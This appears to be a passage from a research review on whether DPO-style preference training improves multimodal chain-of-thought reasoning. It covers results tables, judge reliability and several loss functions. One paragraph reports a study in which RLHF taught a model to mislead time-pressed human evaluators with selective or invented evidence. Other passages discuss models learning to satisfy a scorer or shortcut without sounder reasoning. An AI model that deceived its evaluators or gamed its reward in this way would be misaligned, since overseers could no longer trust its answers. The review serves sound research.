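Plain DPO raised accuracy with reasoning chains by 15.7 points and beat SFT by 4.2 points. But the model still scored lower when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, by 2.3 points before training and 3.1 points after DPO. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that DPO and its variants struggle to improve chain-of-thought reasoning.

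The unfinished responses may explain much of that loss. If all of the 16.4% counted as wrong on this test, plain DPO was right in about 87% of the responses it finished (72.7 out of 83.6), well above MPO's score. This probably overstates DPO's accuracy, since the model may get stuck mostly on hard questions, and the 16.4% may come from a different test. Still, the DPO model could have more trouble ending its chains than reasoning within them.

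The difference between the two scores is also a poor measure of reasoning, because it grows both when chains improve and when direct answers get worse. Adding an SFT loss to cDPO lowered both scores but widened the difference from 0.6 to 2.6 points. A method called ORPO had the largest difference in the experiment, 7.3 points, mainly because its direct answers reached only 66.6%.

Even a good model shouldn't always gain from writing out a chain of reasoning. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) compared answering with and without a chain across many visual tasks and found that chains helped inconsistently. On perception tasks, they had little or no benefit and sometimes made results worse. If the task is only to read the number on a sign, a chain mostly gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

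The table raises a different doubt because direct answers improved by 18.4 points under MPO, not far behind the 22.1 points for answers with reasoning chains, even though all the training responses contained chains. The model may have learned to carry out some of the steps without writing them down. It may also have learned which kinds of answer tend to be right on M3CoT, since it trained on questions from the same source. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

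Training on the full MMPR dataset gave chain-of-thought answers a clearer advantage on MathVista, where MPO raised their accuracy by 10.2 points and that of direct answers by 6.2. SFT on the chosen responses alone reached 64.2% with chain-of-thought, so the preference part of the training added 2.8 points on MathVista, compared with 11.4 on M3CoT.

### Was the SFT loss the key?

Wang and colleagues call the SFT loss a key component for improving reasoning chains. The evidence is good for plain DPO, where adding the SFT loss raised accuracy with reasoning chains from 72.7% to 78.9%. When they cut the weight of the SFT loss in their own method from 1 to 0.01, answering with reasoning chains again did worse than answering directly.

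The rest of the table fits the claim less well. BCO scored 78.4% with or without the SFT loss, and cDPO fell from 76.8% to 74.2% when the loss was added. DPO combined with BCO reached 78.5% without the SFT loss. So plain DPO needed some correction in this experiment, but the SFT loss was not the only one that worked.

Most of the gaps near the top of the table are too small to rank the methods. MPO leads DPO with an SFT loss by 0.2 points, but a score near 78% on M3CoT would have a standard error of about 0.7 points even if the test used all of the about 3,600 questions outside the training set. When Wang and colleagues trained on the full MMPR dataset instead, DPO with an SFT loss did better than MPO on M3CoT (80.4% versus 79.2%) and worse on MathVista (66.4% versus 67.0%).

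They also conclude from TR-DPO's poor result that the reference model should stay frozen. But ORPO, which has no reference model and a built-in SFT loss, scored 73.9% with chains, slightly more than plain DPO.

The idea of adding an SFT loss came from work on text. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on three benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems). The model wrote 20 or 30 solutions to each training problem, and solutions with correct final answers were paired with solutions with incorrect ones. Training used DPO plus the same length-averaged SFT loss that MPO later included. The updated model then wrote new solutions for the next round.

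| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on chosen responses | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO + SFT loss, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO + SFT loss, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

On the two mathematics benchmarks, plain DPO did worse than SFT, and on MATH it did not help. Running SFT first didn't solve the problem, so the SFT loss had to be present during preference training. But on ARC-Challenge, plain DPO beat SFT, and the SFT loss added only one or two points.

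M3CoT resembles ARC-Challenge in this respect, and both are multiple-choice tests. Two cases don't establish a rule, but they are a reason not to assume that M3CoT results carry over to problems where the model has to produce the answer itself. Pang and colleagues took the responses in their pairs from the model they were training, and they say it is unclear whether the SFT loss is necessary when the responses come from elsewhere.

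### DPO after learning from worked solutions

A second multimodal study used DPO without an SFT loss and still improved reasoning chains, though only slightly. In *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA model that had seen very few reasoning chains in training. They first tested whether training on short answers would teach it to reason. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, training on 26,000 short answers raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73.1% when the model answered directly, but only from 71.2% to 71.8% when it wrote out a reasoning chain.

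They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the questions and short answers from nine datasets and had it write a reasoning chain for each. They dropped every example in which GPT-4o's answer disagreed with the given one, which left 193,000 chains. Some of the given answers were wrong. For example, one question asked which body part a doctor works on, and the given answer was "heart", although the sign in the photograph reads "Dr. Eileen Eng Dentist".

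After SFT on these chains, the model generated 32 solutions to each question from ChartQA, A-OKVQA (questions about photographs that need everyday knowledge) and two mathematics datasets. Zhang and colleagues kept the questions that the model got right between 25% and 85% of the time and labelled each solution by its final answer. This gave 64,800 pairs for plain DPO. The filter probably removed many questions with wrong recorded answers, because a competent model would rarely give those answers.

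The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks. Every model also trained on a few hundred examples that taught it the required answer format.

| Training | Direct answer | With reasoning chain |
|---|---|---|
| Format examples only | 65.5 | 62.7 |
| SFT on short answers | 71.1 | 65.6 |
| SFT on chains | 69.7 | 73.2 |
| SFT on both | 72.8 | 74.4 |
| SFT on both, then DPO | 73.0 | 75.3 |

SFT accounted for most of the improvement. Writing reasoning chains lowered the score by 2.8 points before SFT and raised it by 1.6 afterwards, and DPO then increased the gain to 2.3. This shows that DPO can favour reasoning chains without an SFT loss term, at least in a model that has already learned to write them. The SFT model still did better with direct answers on three of the eight benchmarks, two of which mostly involve finding text in an image.

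The training settings may explain why DPO was less destructive here. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the rate in the M3CoT experiments. Wang and colleagues also tried the lower rate, which gave a smaller improvement, but only with the SFT loss included. Their results therefore don't show whether plain DPO would have produced so much repetition at that rate. The batch sizes also differed (32 pairs versus 256), so the two rates are not directly comparable.

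Zhang and colleagues also cut every response to 90 tokens before DPO, and found this crucial. DPO raised accuracy with reasoning chains on ChartQA from 83.0% to 84.2% with the cut, but lowered it to 80.6% without. A-OKVQA showed the same pattern. GPT-4o's chains were typically around 100 words long, so if the model's own were similar, the cut must have removed the final answer from many responses. In those pairs, DPO compared only the earlier part of the reasoning, although the label still came from the missing answer.

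The improvement spread beyond the training questions. Scores rose on seven of the eight benchmarks, although the pairs covered only three subject areas. Accuracy also rose from 40.1% to 42.6% on MMMU, a separate test of college-level questions. But a comparison model trained on 80,000 pairs about hallucination reached 42.3%, so most of the MMMU gain didn't depend on reasoning pairs. The reasoning pairs made more difference on benchmarks closer to the training data, such as ChartQA, where the hallucination pairs brought no gain.

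Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the DPO model's implicit reward could identify correct solutions. On MathVista, a single sampled solution was right 43.1% of the time. Choosing the solution with the highest implicit reward out of 128 raised this only to 45.3%, while a simple majority vote over the answers reached 52.2%. Weighting the votes by implicit reward gave 53.3%. The implicit reward therefore helps identify correct solutions, but much less than agreement between solutions does.

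DPO helped least where the chains were weakest. When applied to the model trained on short answers, it raised accuracy with chains on ChartQA by 0.5 points, to 72.3%. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is SFT on the model's own correct solutions, raised it by 6.1 points, to 77.9%. The comparison is somewhat uneven because rejection sampling used 260,000 examples from all the datasets. It also cut the model's accuracy with chains on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, from 63.6% to 25.1%.

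After SFT on GPT-4o's chains, the order reversed, and DPO did better than rejection-sampling fine-tuning. DPO improved results on all three of ChartQA, A-OKVQA and MathVista, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same three areas improved only ChartQA. Preference training may work best on a model that already reasons fairly well and makes mistakes it can avoid.

### Later tests in 2025 and 2026

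The most detailed follow-up is the InternVL developers' own *InternVL3* (2025), which reports scores on seven reasoning benchmarks before and after MPO for seven models, from one billion to 78 billion parameters. The developers trained all seven models on the same 300,000 or so pairs. The models' average scores rose by 0.5 to 4.5 points, far less than the gain on M3CoT, which was not among the seven benchmarks.

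Of the 49 individual scores, 37 rose, four stayed the same and eight fell. All the falls were in the models with one, two and nine billion parameters. On MathVista, for instance, the 2-billion-parameter model dropped from 59.0% to 57.0%, while the 78-billion-parameter model rose from 74.0% to 79.0%. The gains also varied widely between tests. The 38-billion-parameter model had the biggest average gain, but over 40% of it came from a single benchmark, DynaMath, where its score rose from 22.2% to 35.3%.

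One possible reason for the weak results in the smallest models is that they were trained on other models' solutions and mistakes, since the 8-, 38- and 78-billion-parameter models generated all the responses. This would not obviously explain the modest gain of the 9-billion-parameter model, which is about the same size as the smallest of those three.

*InternVL3* attributes the gains mainly to the training algorithm, because the MPO data was a subset of the SFT data. However, the models generated the paired responses after SFT, so the responses were new even if the questions were not. A fairer test would be to continue SFT on the same models using only the chosen responses.

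Other developers have since adopted MPO. *AndesVL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models for mobile phones, using MMPR and MPO to train the standard models and online reinforcement learning to train the versions that write long reasoning chains. *InternVL3.5* (2025) uses MPO as a stage before online training and reports average gains of up to 3.5 points over SFT on reasoning tasks. The Chinese company Skywork used a reward model to help create its preference pairs, and *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) reports a rise from 69.2% to 73.5% on MathVista with this data. *Skywork R1V2* (2025) found that its version of MPO substantially reduced repetitive chains and needlessly long reasoning, the opposite of plain DPO's effect on InternVL2-8B.

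Fewer studies have compared plain DPO directly with SFT or MPO. *S2H-DPO* (2026) found that DPO beat SFT across its benchmarks on questions that involve several images. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) found that the image encoder's output was more useful for other visual tasks after DPO or MPO than after SFT. MPO did slightly better than DPO on questions that depend on vision or knowledge, but the two methods did equally well when the researchers tested the encoder without the language model.

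## Why can a preferred answer rest on unsound reasoning?

A preference label gives no reason for the choice between two responses. If both contain reasoning chains, the chosen one may have the better chain, or it may only have the better answer. The argument that such labels can reward unsound reasoning has four steps:

1. Each preference pair has a single label, which applies to whole responses.
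2. The label usually depends on the final answer, or on the overall impression of a human or AI judge.
3. Different chains can lead to the same answer, and some of those chains are unsound.
4. A response can therefore receive the "chosen" label even though its chain is unsound.

*Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) describes a LLaVA model that had to pick the smallest of three Xbox consoles in a photograph. The model correctly picked the middle one, but wrote in its chain of thought that the middle console was larger than the others.

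The argument doesn't show how common unsound chains are among chosen responses, which depends on where the labels come from and how often an unsound chain happens to reach the correct answer.

### Labels from the final answer

A program that labels responses by outcome checks only the final answer, so it misses even obvious contradictions in the reasoning. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, show a response whose reasoning chain derives −11 but whose final answer is 10. The response passes because the known answer is 10. When they trained a model online with rewards for correct answers only, its accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of responses whose answer was both correct and consistent with the chain stayed at about 47%.

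Some errors don't affect the answer because they come after the model has settled on it. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tracked the probability of each answer as the reasoning chain grew. When the standard version of Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly, it had settled on its answer after 1.3 steps on average, compared with 4.8 steps for the version trained for long reasoning. In both cases, later steps rarely changed the answer, so a false statement in one of them would usually leave the outcome label unchanged.

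Accuracy can even fall while the statements about the image improve. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on MMVP, a benchmark of fine visual details. A judge model found that 8.4% of the steps describing the image were wrong or unsupported, and the model answered 35.0% of the questions correctly. They used a second model to detect these faulty steps and had the first model rewrite them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the detector, the share of faulty steps fell to 1.7% and accuracy rose to 39.7%. With a Qwen model, the share fell almost as far, to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%. MMVP is a small test, so a difference of a few points could be noise, but accuracy was a poor guide to how well the steps described the image.

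Most steps, however, are free of hallucination. *MM-THEBench* (2026) reports scores generally above 90 out of 100 on this measure for models that write long reasoning chains. Many chains can still contain a hallucination even when the rate per step is low. If each of ten steps independently had a 5% chance of containing one, about 40% of the chains would contain at least one.

### Labels from people

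A human annotator can check a reasoning chain against the image and could notice that the triangle diagram has no 70° label. But annotators often have little time, and a persuasive response can mislead them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's answers within a time limit. In one text-only task, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. RLHF made the evaluators approve more answers but barely raised the number of correct ones. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41% of its answers before and 65% after. The trained model had learned to support its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. This experiment used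 PPO and a reward model, but DPO pairs labelled by the same evaluators would presumably contain the same kinds of mistakes.

Even when a model isn't persuasive, people may disagree about which reasoning chain is better. In *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), a study of reasoning about audio, two annotators compared 96 pairs of chains and agreed on which had the better reasoning only half the time, no better than chance. When both checked the same chain for hallucinations, at least one reported a hallucination in 26% of cases, but both did in only 5%.

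Annotators agree more when they answer a narrower question. For *Multi-Crit* (2025), nine doctoral students compared responses on one criterion at a time, such as whether the visual details were accurate. Their agreement on reasoning tasks was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotation took 289 hours, which helps explain why few developers label millions of pairs this way. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) had difficulty getting consistent judgements and improved agreement by asking annotators to focus on major errors and omissions. That is sensible for an evaluation, but an annotator might not count a misread angle as a major error if the final answer is correct.

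### Labels from AI judges

An AI judge can read far more reasoning chains than a person can. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as judges, most of them released in 2025, and found that their reliability varied greatly with the task.

One task tested whether a judge model could spot a flaw in a reasoning chain that had a correct answer. The researchers took good chains for easy questions, inserted one error into each without changing the final answer, and asked the judge to choose between the two versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the flawed chain 99% of the time for errors about the image and 97% for logical errors. The other large models scored about 90% or more on both, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 55% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Errors that models make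 on their own may be harder to find than these planted ones, because the judge has no clean copy of the same chain to compare against.

Judges did much worse on pairs that resemble typical preference data, where the same model wrote one correct and one incorrect solution. On short chains, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct solution 74% of the time, and the other 19 models chose it 46% to 61% of the time. When choosing between a bare correct answer and a detailed chain with a wrong answer, 17 of the 20 models chose the correct answer less than 10% of the time. This test used questions that every model writing the solutions had failed, so the judges may not have known the answers either. Still, they strongly favoured the detailed chain rather than choosing at random.

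Style also affects the labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that both reward models and AI judges favoured vague text more than people did. When judging a reasoning chain, they could favour "the angles are related" over a specific claim that someone could check against the diagram.

Some judges can't check the image. Jia and colleagues used a text-only model as a judge and told it not to count a detail as an error if it could plausibly have come from the image and nothing in the text contradicted it. This is fair to correct chains, but it would also let the invented 70° label pass. Judges that see the image are better able to check such details, but they agree only partly with people. Across four judges in the study by Uppaal and colleagues, correlations with human ratings of whether steps matched the image ranged from 0.45 to 0.69.

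### A worked example with guessing

How much do these weaknesses matter? For outcome labels, a simple example gives a rough idea. Suppose a model answers questions with four options, and 40% of its chains are sound. A tenth of the sound chains end in a slip, such as writing down the wrong option letter. The unsound chains amount to guesses, so a quarter of them reach the correct answer. For every 100 responses:

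| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound chain | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Unsound chain | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

Chosen responses come from the "correct answer" column, and 15 of those 51 are unsound, or 29%. Rejected responses come from the "wrong answer" column, and 4 of those 49 are sound, or 8%. If a program pairs correct and wrong responses at random, the chains in the resulting pairs compare as follows:

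| Chain in chosen response | Chain in rejected response | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Unsound | 65% |
| Unsound | Unsound | 27% |
| Sound | Sound | 6% |
| Unsound | Sound | 2% |

About two thirds of the pairs therefore rank a sound chain above an unsound one, and only 2% do the reverse. Most of the remaining pairs compare two unsound chains, one of which happens to reach the correct answer.

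The results depend heavily on how easy the answer is to guess. If the model has to produce the answer itself and an unsound chain is right only 2% of the time, the unsound share of chosen responses falls from 29% to about 3%. The share rises when questions are harder. On a four-option question where only 10% of chains are sound, 71% of the correct responses would be unsound. Developers often most want a model to learn from hard questions.

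### When outcome labels help and when they fail

The example also shows why outcome labels can improve reasoning. Let *s* be the probability that a sound chain ends in the correct answer, and *u* the same probability for an unsound chain. Among pairs that contain one chain of each kind, the share in which the sound chain is the chosen one is

$$\frac{s(1-u)}{s(1-u)+u(1-s)}$$

With *s* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.25, this comes to 96%, whatever the proportion of sound chains in the data. Whenever *s* is greater than *u*, the labels favour sound chains on average, even if most of the model's chains are unsound.

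Lucky guesses add noise to the preference data. If nothing else distinguishes unsound chains that guess correctly from those that guess wrongly, pairs comparing the two push the model in no consistent direction, and their effects tend to cancel over a large dataset. A developer with enough data could tolerate many such pairs.

Preference labels can favour unsound reasoning when a shortcut works reliably. Suppose the diagrams in a set of geometry questions are drawn to scale, and the model learns to pick the option that looks closest to the angle in the picture and then writes a chain of reasoning to fit. If sound reasoning is right 90% of the time and the shortcut is too, the sound chain is preferred in 50% of the pairs where only one answer is right. If the shortcut is right 95% of the time, that share falls to 32%. Collecting more of the same data only makes the preference for the shortcut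 clearer, so a developer would need different pairs, such as ones with diagrams that are not to scale.

Some unsound methods also reach the correct answer more often than others. In the 27% of pairs that compare two unsound chains, the chosen response may come from a method that succeeds more often than blind guessing. DPO can then train the model to favour that method over other unsound ones, even though the dataset as a whole favours sound reasoning.

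### Multiple-choice training in practice

In *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in real models. They used online reinforcement learning rather than DPO, but their reward depended on the same information as an outcome label.

In one experiment, training a model on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, raised accuracy by 12.0 points with open answers but only 5.6 points with multiple-choice questions. Rewards for lucky guesses could explain the difference. Another possible reason is that a model that can guess starts from a higher score and has less room to improve.

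A manual check provides more direct evidence. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers took 100 questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly and compared its reasoning with published solutions. They call the faulty chains "unfaithful", but they were checking whether the reasoning was sound. The table also lists the model's accuracy on each benchmark. ScienceQA contains school science questions, and We-Math and MathVision contain mathematics problems.

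| Benchmark | Accuracy | Unsound chains per 100 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 73.7% | 11 |
| M3CoT | 65.5% | 14 |
| We-Math | 62.5% | 15 |
| MathVerse | 57.7% | 16 |
| MMMU | 45.7% | 30 |
| MathVision | 24.1% | 64 |

On average, 25 of every 100 correct answers came with an unsound chain, and the number rises steadily as accuracy falls. This is the pattern guessing would produce. The rates from the worked example (90% correct for sound chains and 25% for unsound ones) would imply 14 unsound chains per 100 correct answers at 65.5% accuracy, where the check found 14, and 37 at 45.7% accuracy, where it found 30.

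The exact counts are less certain than the pattern. Comparing a chain with a published solution could penalise a valid alternative method, although two AI judges that rated the same chains gave similar averages of 22 and 23. The researchers also tested how often the model slips to a wrong answer after sound reasoning. They removed the final answers from chains that a person had approved and had the model complete each chain four times. It nearly always gave the same answer, so the 10% slip rate in the worked example is probably too high. Without slips, 27% of the chosen responses in the example would be unsound instead of 29%.

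Their remedy, Self-Consistency Sampling (SCS), is based on the idea that a sound chain should lead to the same answer each time the model finishes it. During training, the model writes a full response. The method then cuts off the end of the chain, adds slight noise to the image and has the model complete the chain several times. If *N* completions produce *k* different answers, the response earns a bonus of

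$$r_{\mathrm{con}} = c\,\frac{N-k}{N}$$

where *c* sets the size of the bonus. With four completions, the bonus is 0.75*c* if all the answers agree and zero if they are all different. The method adds this bonus to the usual reward for a correct answer.

SCS raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the six benchmarks with all four reinforcement learning algorithms tested. The gain was 7.7 points with RLOO, which without the bonus had done worse than SFT, and between 0.9 and 2.0 points with the others. SCS also made training with RLOO take about 38% longer.

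There is less evidence that SCS made the chains sounder. In a second manual check, an average of 21.2 out of every 100 correct answers had unsound chains after SCS training, compared with 25.0 for the original model. The number fell on all six benchmarks, but the check didn't include a model trained with ordinary outcome rewards, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the consistency bonus. A more accurate model should also have fewer lucky guesses among its correct answers.

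Consistent answers can also rest on unsound reasoning. If the triangle solution is cut off after the invented 70° label, the model will probably reach 110° every time and earn the full bonus. SCS can discourage guesses that vary between attempts, but it doesn't penalize a false statement that always leads to the same answer.

### Scoring the chain as well as the answer

Another approach is to judge the reasoning chain directly. In *Knowing the Answer Isn't Enough*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) argue that multimodal models often have the knowledge to answer a question but follow a bad reasoning path. Their main evidence is that models are much more likely to answer correctly at least once in many attempts than on a single attempt.

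This gap shows that a model's answers vary, but it doesn't show that the successful attempts contain sound reasoning. A model guessing at random among four options would be right at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time. MMBench and MMStar, the two benchmarks with results plotted for up to 128 attempts, are both multiple-choice tests.

Their training method, Path-Select Optimization (PSO), has two stages. The first uses SFT and then GRPO, an online reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same question. Its rewards depend on the final answer and the format. The second stage uses an online version of DPO:

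1. The model writes eight responses to a question.
2. Each response receives a total score *R* = λ*R*ₜ + (1 − λ)*R*ₒ, where *R*ₒ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *R*ₜ is a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the chain.
3. The response with the highest total becomes the chosen one, the response with the lowest total becomes the rejected one, and DPO updates the model.
4. Low-scoring responses go into a memory. When the same question comes up again, the prompt includes some of them as examples of mistakes to avoid.

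If all eight answers are correct, outcome labels can't produce a pair, but PSO can still use the chain score to pair the best chain, as the preferred one, with the worst. A good chain with a wrong answer can outrank a bad chain with a correct answer, but only if λ is above 0.5.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three benchmarks, including versions of PSO with one part removed or replaced.

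| Training | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 67.5 | 44.0 | 57.4 |
| SFT and GRPO | 69.5 | 45.8 | 58.7 |
| PSO without the chain score | 69.8 | 45.3 | 59.2 |
| PSO with pairs collected beforehand | 68.9 | 46.1 | 58.9 |
| PSO without the memory | 70.0 | 46.3 | 59.0 |
| PSO | 70.8 | 47.6 | 60.9 |

The chain score added 1.0 to 2.3 points, so it apparently contained some useful information, but these are again scores for final answers. The paper also reports that PSO improved the chains themselves, which got higher marks for logical soundness and correct reasoning. However, those marks came from the same scoring method that guided the training. The paper acknowledges the risk that a model can learn to score well by such a method without reasoning better.

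The scorer was the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In tests by Chen and colleagues, this model was close to chance at finding planted errors. Choosing between two chains differs from scoring one, but the result gives little reason to trust the model to judge its own reasoning. The scoring instructions covered logic, suitable methods, unsupported assumptions, consistent language and repetition, but didn't explicitly cover whether the statements about the image were true.

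In one of the paper's examples, the PSO model reaches the correct answer through unsound reasoning. The question gives two angles in a circle diagram, 36° and 28°, and asks for a third, with 100°, 72°, 64° and 36° as the options. The model first treats the unknown angle as a central angle and gets 128°. It then tries the angle sum of a triangle and gets 116°, notes that this isn't one of the options, and subtracts it from 180° to get 64°. The model never uses the circle's equal radii, on which the standard solution depends, yet the paper presents its response as an example of step-by-step correction.

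## Does a preference between whole responses train the steps or mainly the answer?

Training on a preference pair that favours the sounder of two reasoning chains could still do little to improve the model's reasoning, because the loss can fall as the model learns to prefer the better answer, even if its preference between the chains hardly changes. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Matters*, looked for this problem in multimodal models that always write a chain before the answer. They concluded that DPO on whole responses mainly teaches a preference for better answers, and added a loss term to correct this.

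The evidence concerns hallucination, mostly objects that a model mentions but the image doesn't contain. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called OPA-DPO. GPT-4V first corrects the model's responses. SFT then trains the model on the corrected versions and other good responses, and DPO trains it to prefer these to its original responses. On Object HalBench, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 55.7% to 28.0% after SFT and to 13.0% after DPO.

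Unlike plain DPO, OPA-DPO weights sentences by how serious GPT-4V judged their hallucinations to be. It also adds loss terms that compare the original image with a distorted one and keep the chosen responses from losing probability. A bias found in OPA-DPO may therefore not occur in plain DPO.

### Signs of a bias towards the answer

Kong and colleagues split each response into a reasoning chain and an answer and tracked both during training. The trained model's preference for the chosen response, measured against the reference model, grew faster on the answers than on the chains.

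They then built a control in which both responses have the same chain and only the answers differ. With *c* for a chain, *a* for an answer, and *w* and *l* for the chosen and rejected versions, the two kinds of pair are

$$\text{ordinary: } (c_w, a_w) \succ (c_l, a_l) \qquad\qquad \text{answer-only: } (c_w, a_w) \succ (c_w, a_l)$$

When the two responses in a preference pair share the same reasoning chain and differ only in the answer, the gradients on the chain's tokens cancel exactly, so the preference directly trains only the answer tokens. The model trained on these pairs still scored close to OPA-DPO on hallucination.

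Finally, they measured hallucination separately in the chains and answers that the model wrote after OPA-DPO training. Hallucination had decreased overall, but the chains still mentioned absent objects more often than the answers did.

The answer-only control is the most direct test, but its result has two possible explanations. The model may have learned very little from the differences between chains, or training on answers may have also improved the chains, because the same parameters produce both. The second explanation is plausible for image descriptions, since a model often describes the picture in its chain and again in its answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model describes a butternut squash on top of two bananas in its chain, then repeats the description almost word for word as its answer. If a model learns to leave absent objects out of one description, it will probably leave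 them out of the other too.

A control can also easily score close to a method that has little effect. In the main experiments on four models, OPA-DPO changed the share of hallucinated descriptions by between −5.0 and +3.3 percentage points. The test has 300 images, so a score near 30% has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The control could therefore have lost much of OPA-DPO's benefit and still scored about the same.

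Chains may have a higher hallucination rate partly because they are longer, since a text counts as hallucinated if it mentions even one absent object. If 3% of mentions were wrong in both chains and answers, a chain with 12 mentions would contain at least one error 31% of the time, and an answer with six mentions would contain one 17% of the time.

Faster growth on the answers early in training also does not show where the preference will have the most effect by the end. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) tracked the implicit reward of each token while training text-only models with standard DPO. The tokens with the largest implicit rewards kept changing, and the top 20% early in training had only limited overlap with the top 20% at the end.

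There is better evidence that hallucinations in the chain and in the answer are connected. Kong and colleagues found that when a chain mentioned no absent objects, the answer didn't either, and that hallucinated answers were more common when the chain contained a hallucination. *Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in two models without this training. Several researchers worked on both studies, so the results are not fully independent.

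Errors may spread from the reasoning chain to the answer, as both groups suggest, but a difficult image could also cause errors in the chain and the answer separately. An experimenter could test between these explanations by inserting a mention of an object that isn't in the image into an error-free chain and letting the model finish.

### One answer after two chains

The remedy that Kong and colleagues propose is Reasoning-Conditioned DPO (RC-DPO). It keeps the preferred answer fixed and compares its probability after a good chain with its probability after a bad one. For two responses with different chains and the same answer, the log of the probability ratio splits into two parts:

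$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(c_w, a_w \mid v, x)}{\pi_\theta(c_l, a_w \mid v, x)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(c_w \mid v, x)}{\pi_\theta(c_l \mid v, x)}}_{\text{chain}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid v, x, c_w)}{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid v, x, c_l)}}_{\text{support for the answer}}$$

The chain part measures which chain the model is more likely to write. The support part measures how much more probable the answer is after the good chain. Kong and colleagues argue that ordinary DPO already covers the chain part, so their new term uses only the support part, measured against the reference model:

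$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RC}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid v, x, c_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w \mid v, x, c_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid v, x, c_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w \mid v, x, c_l)}\right)$$

The full loss is the ordinary DPO loss plus 0.1 times this term, with β also set to 0.1.

Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer to the triangle question, 110°, a probability of 90% after a good chain and 60% after a bad one. If training changes these to 95% and 30%, the margin in the new term rises from 0 to 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.69), or about 0.07, and its loss falls from 0.69 to 0.66. More than 90% of this improvement comes from making the correct answer less probable after the bad chain, because its probability after the good chain was already too high to rise much. The probability of a long image description can rise more after a good chain.

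The new term therefore makes the answer depend more on the chain, which is closer to faithfulness than to soundness. It doesn't include the probability of writing either chain, so it doesn't directly make good chains more likely. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) used a related idea in text-only models, adding a loss based on counterfactual chains, which are altered to support a different answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the full method added 7.7 points to a three-billion-parameter model's score for changing its answer when the chain changes.

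RC-DPO is therefore a slightly odd response to the diagnosis that ordinary DPO neglects the chain. It leaves the preference between chains to ordinary DPO, although strengthening that preference would be the obvious remedy. Fang and colleagues did add a loss on the chains themselves, but they kept ordinary DPO as well because training on chains alone could disrupt the response format and make the answers worse.

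### Making good and bad chains

RC-DPO begins with SFT on 10,000 examples, which teaches the model to write its chain in numbered steps. Kong and colleagues then create preference data from another set of 5,000 examples. To find a good chain, they use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible chains and spends more effort on the promising ones. Each node in the tree is a partial chain. The search repeats four operations:

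1. Starting from the question, follow the most promising branch to a partial chain that the search hasn't yet extended.
2. Have the model write up to three possible next steps.
3. Have the model complete each new partial chain and give an answer, then have Qwen3-VL score the result as 0, 1 or 2.
4. Use the score to update the average for every partial chain along the branch.

In the first operation, the search chooses the next node *s′* after node *s* by maximising

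$$Q(s') + \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s') + \epsilon}}$$

where *Q* is the average score so far, *N* is the number of visits, α controls how much the search explores and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The square root is larger for nodes with few visits, so the search also tries less familiar steps. After at most 30 rounds, the response with the highest score becomes the chosen one.

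Kong and colleagues describe the scorer as judging visual accuracy, logic and the correctness of the answer, but its instructions cover only hallucination and relevance. They also require it to treat anything it can't confirm from the image as unsupported. These instructions suit image descriptions better than mathematics. In the triangle solution, the scorer might accept the tick marks but mark down the 70° angle, because the model has to calculate that angle rather than read it from the diagram.

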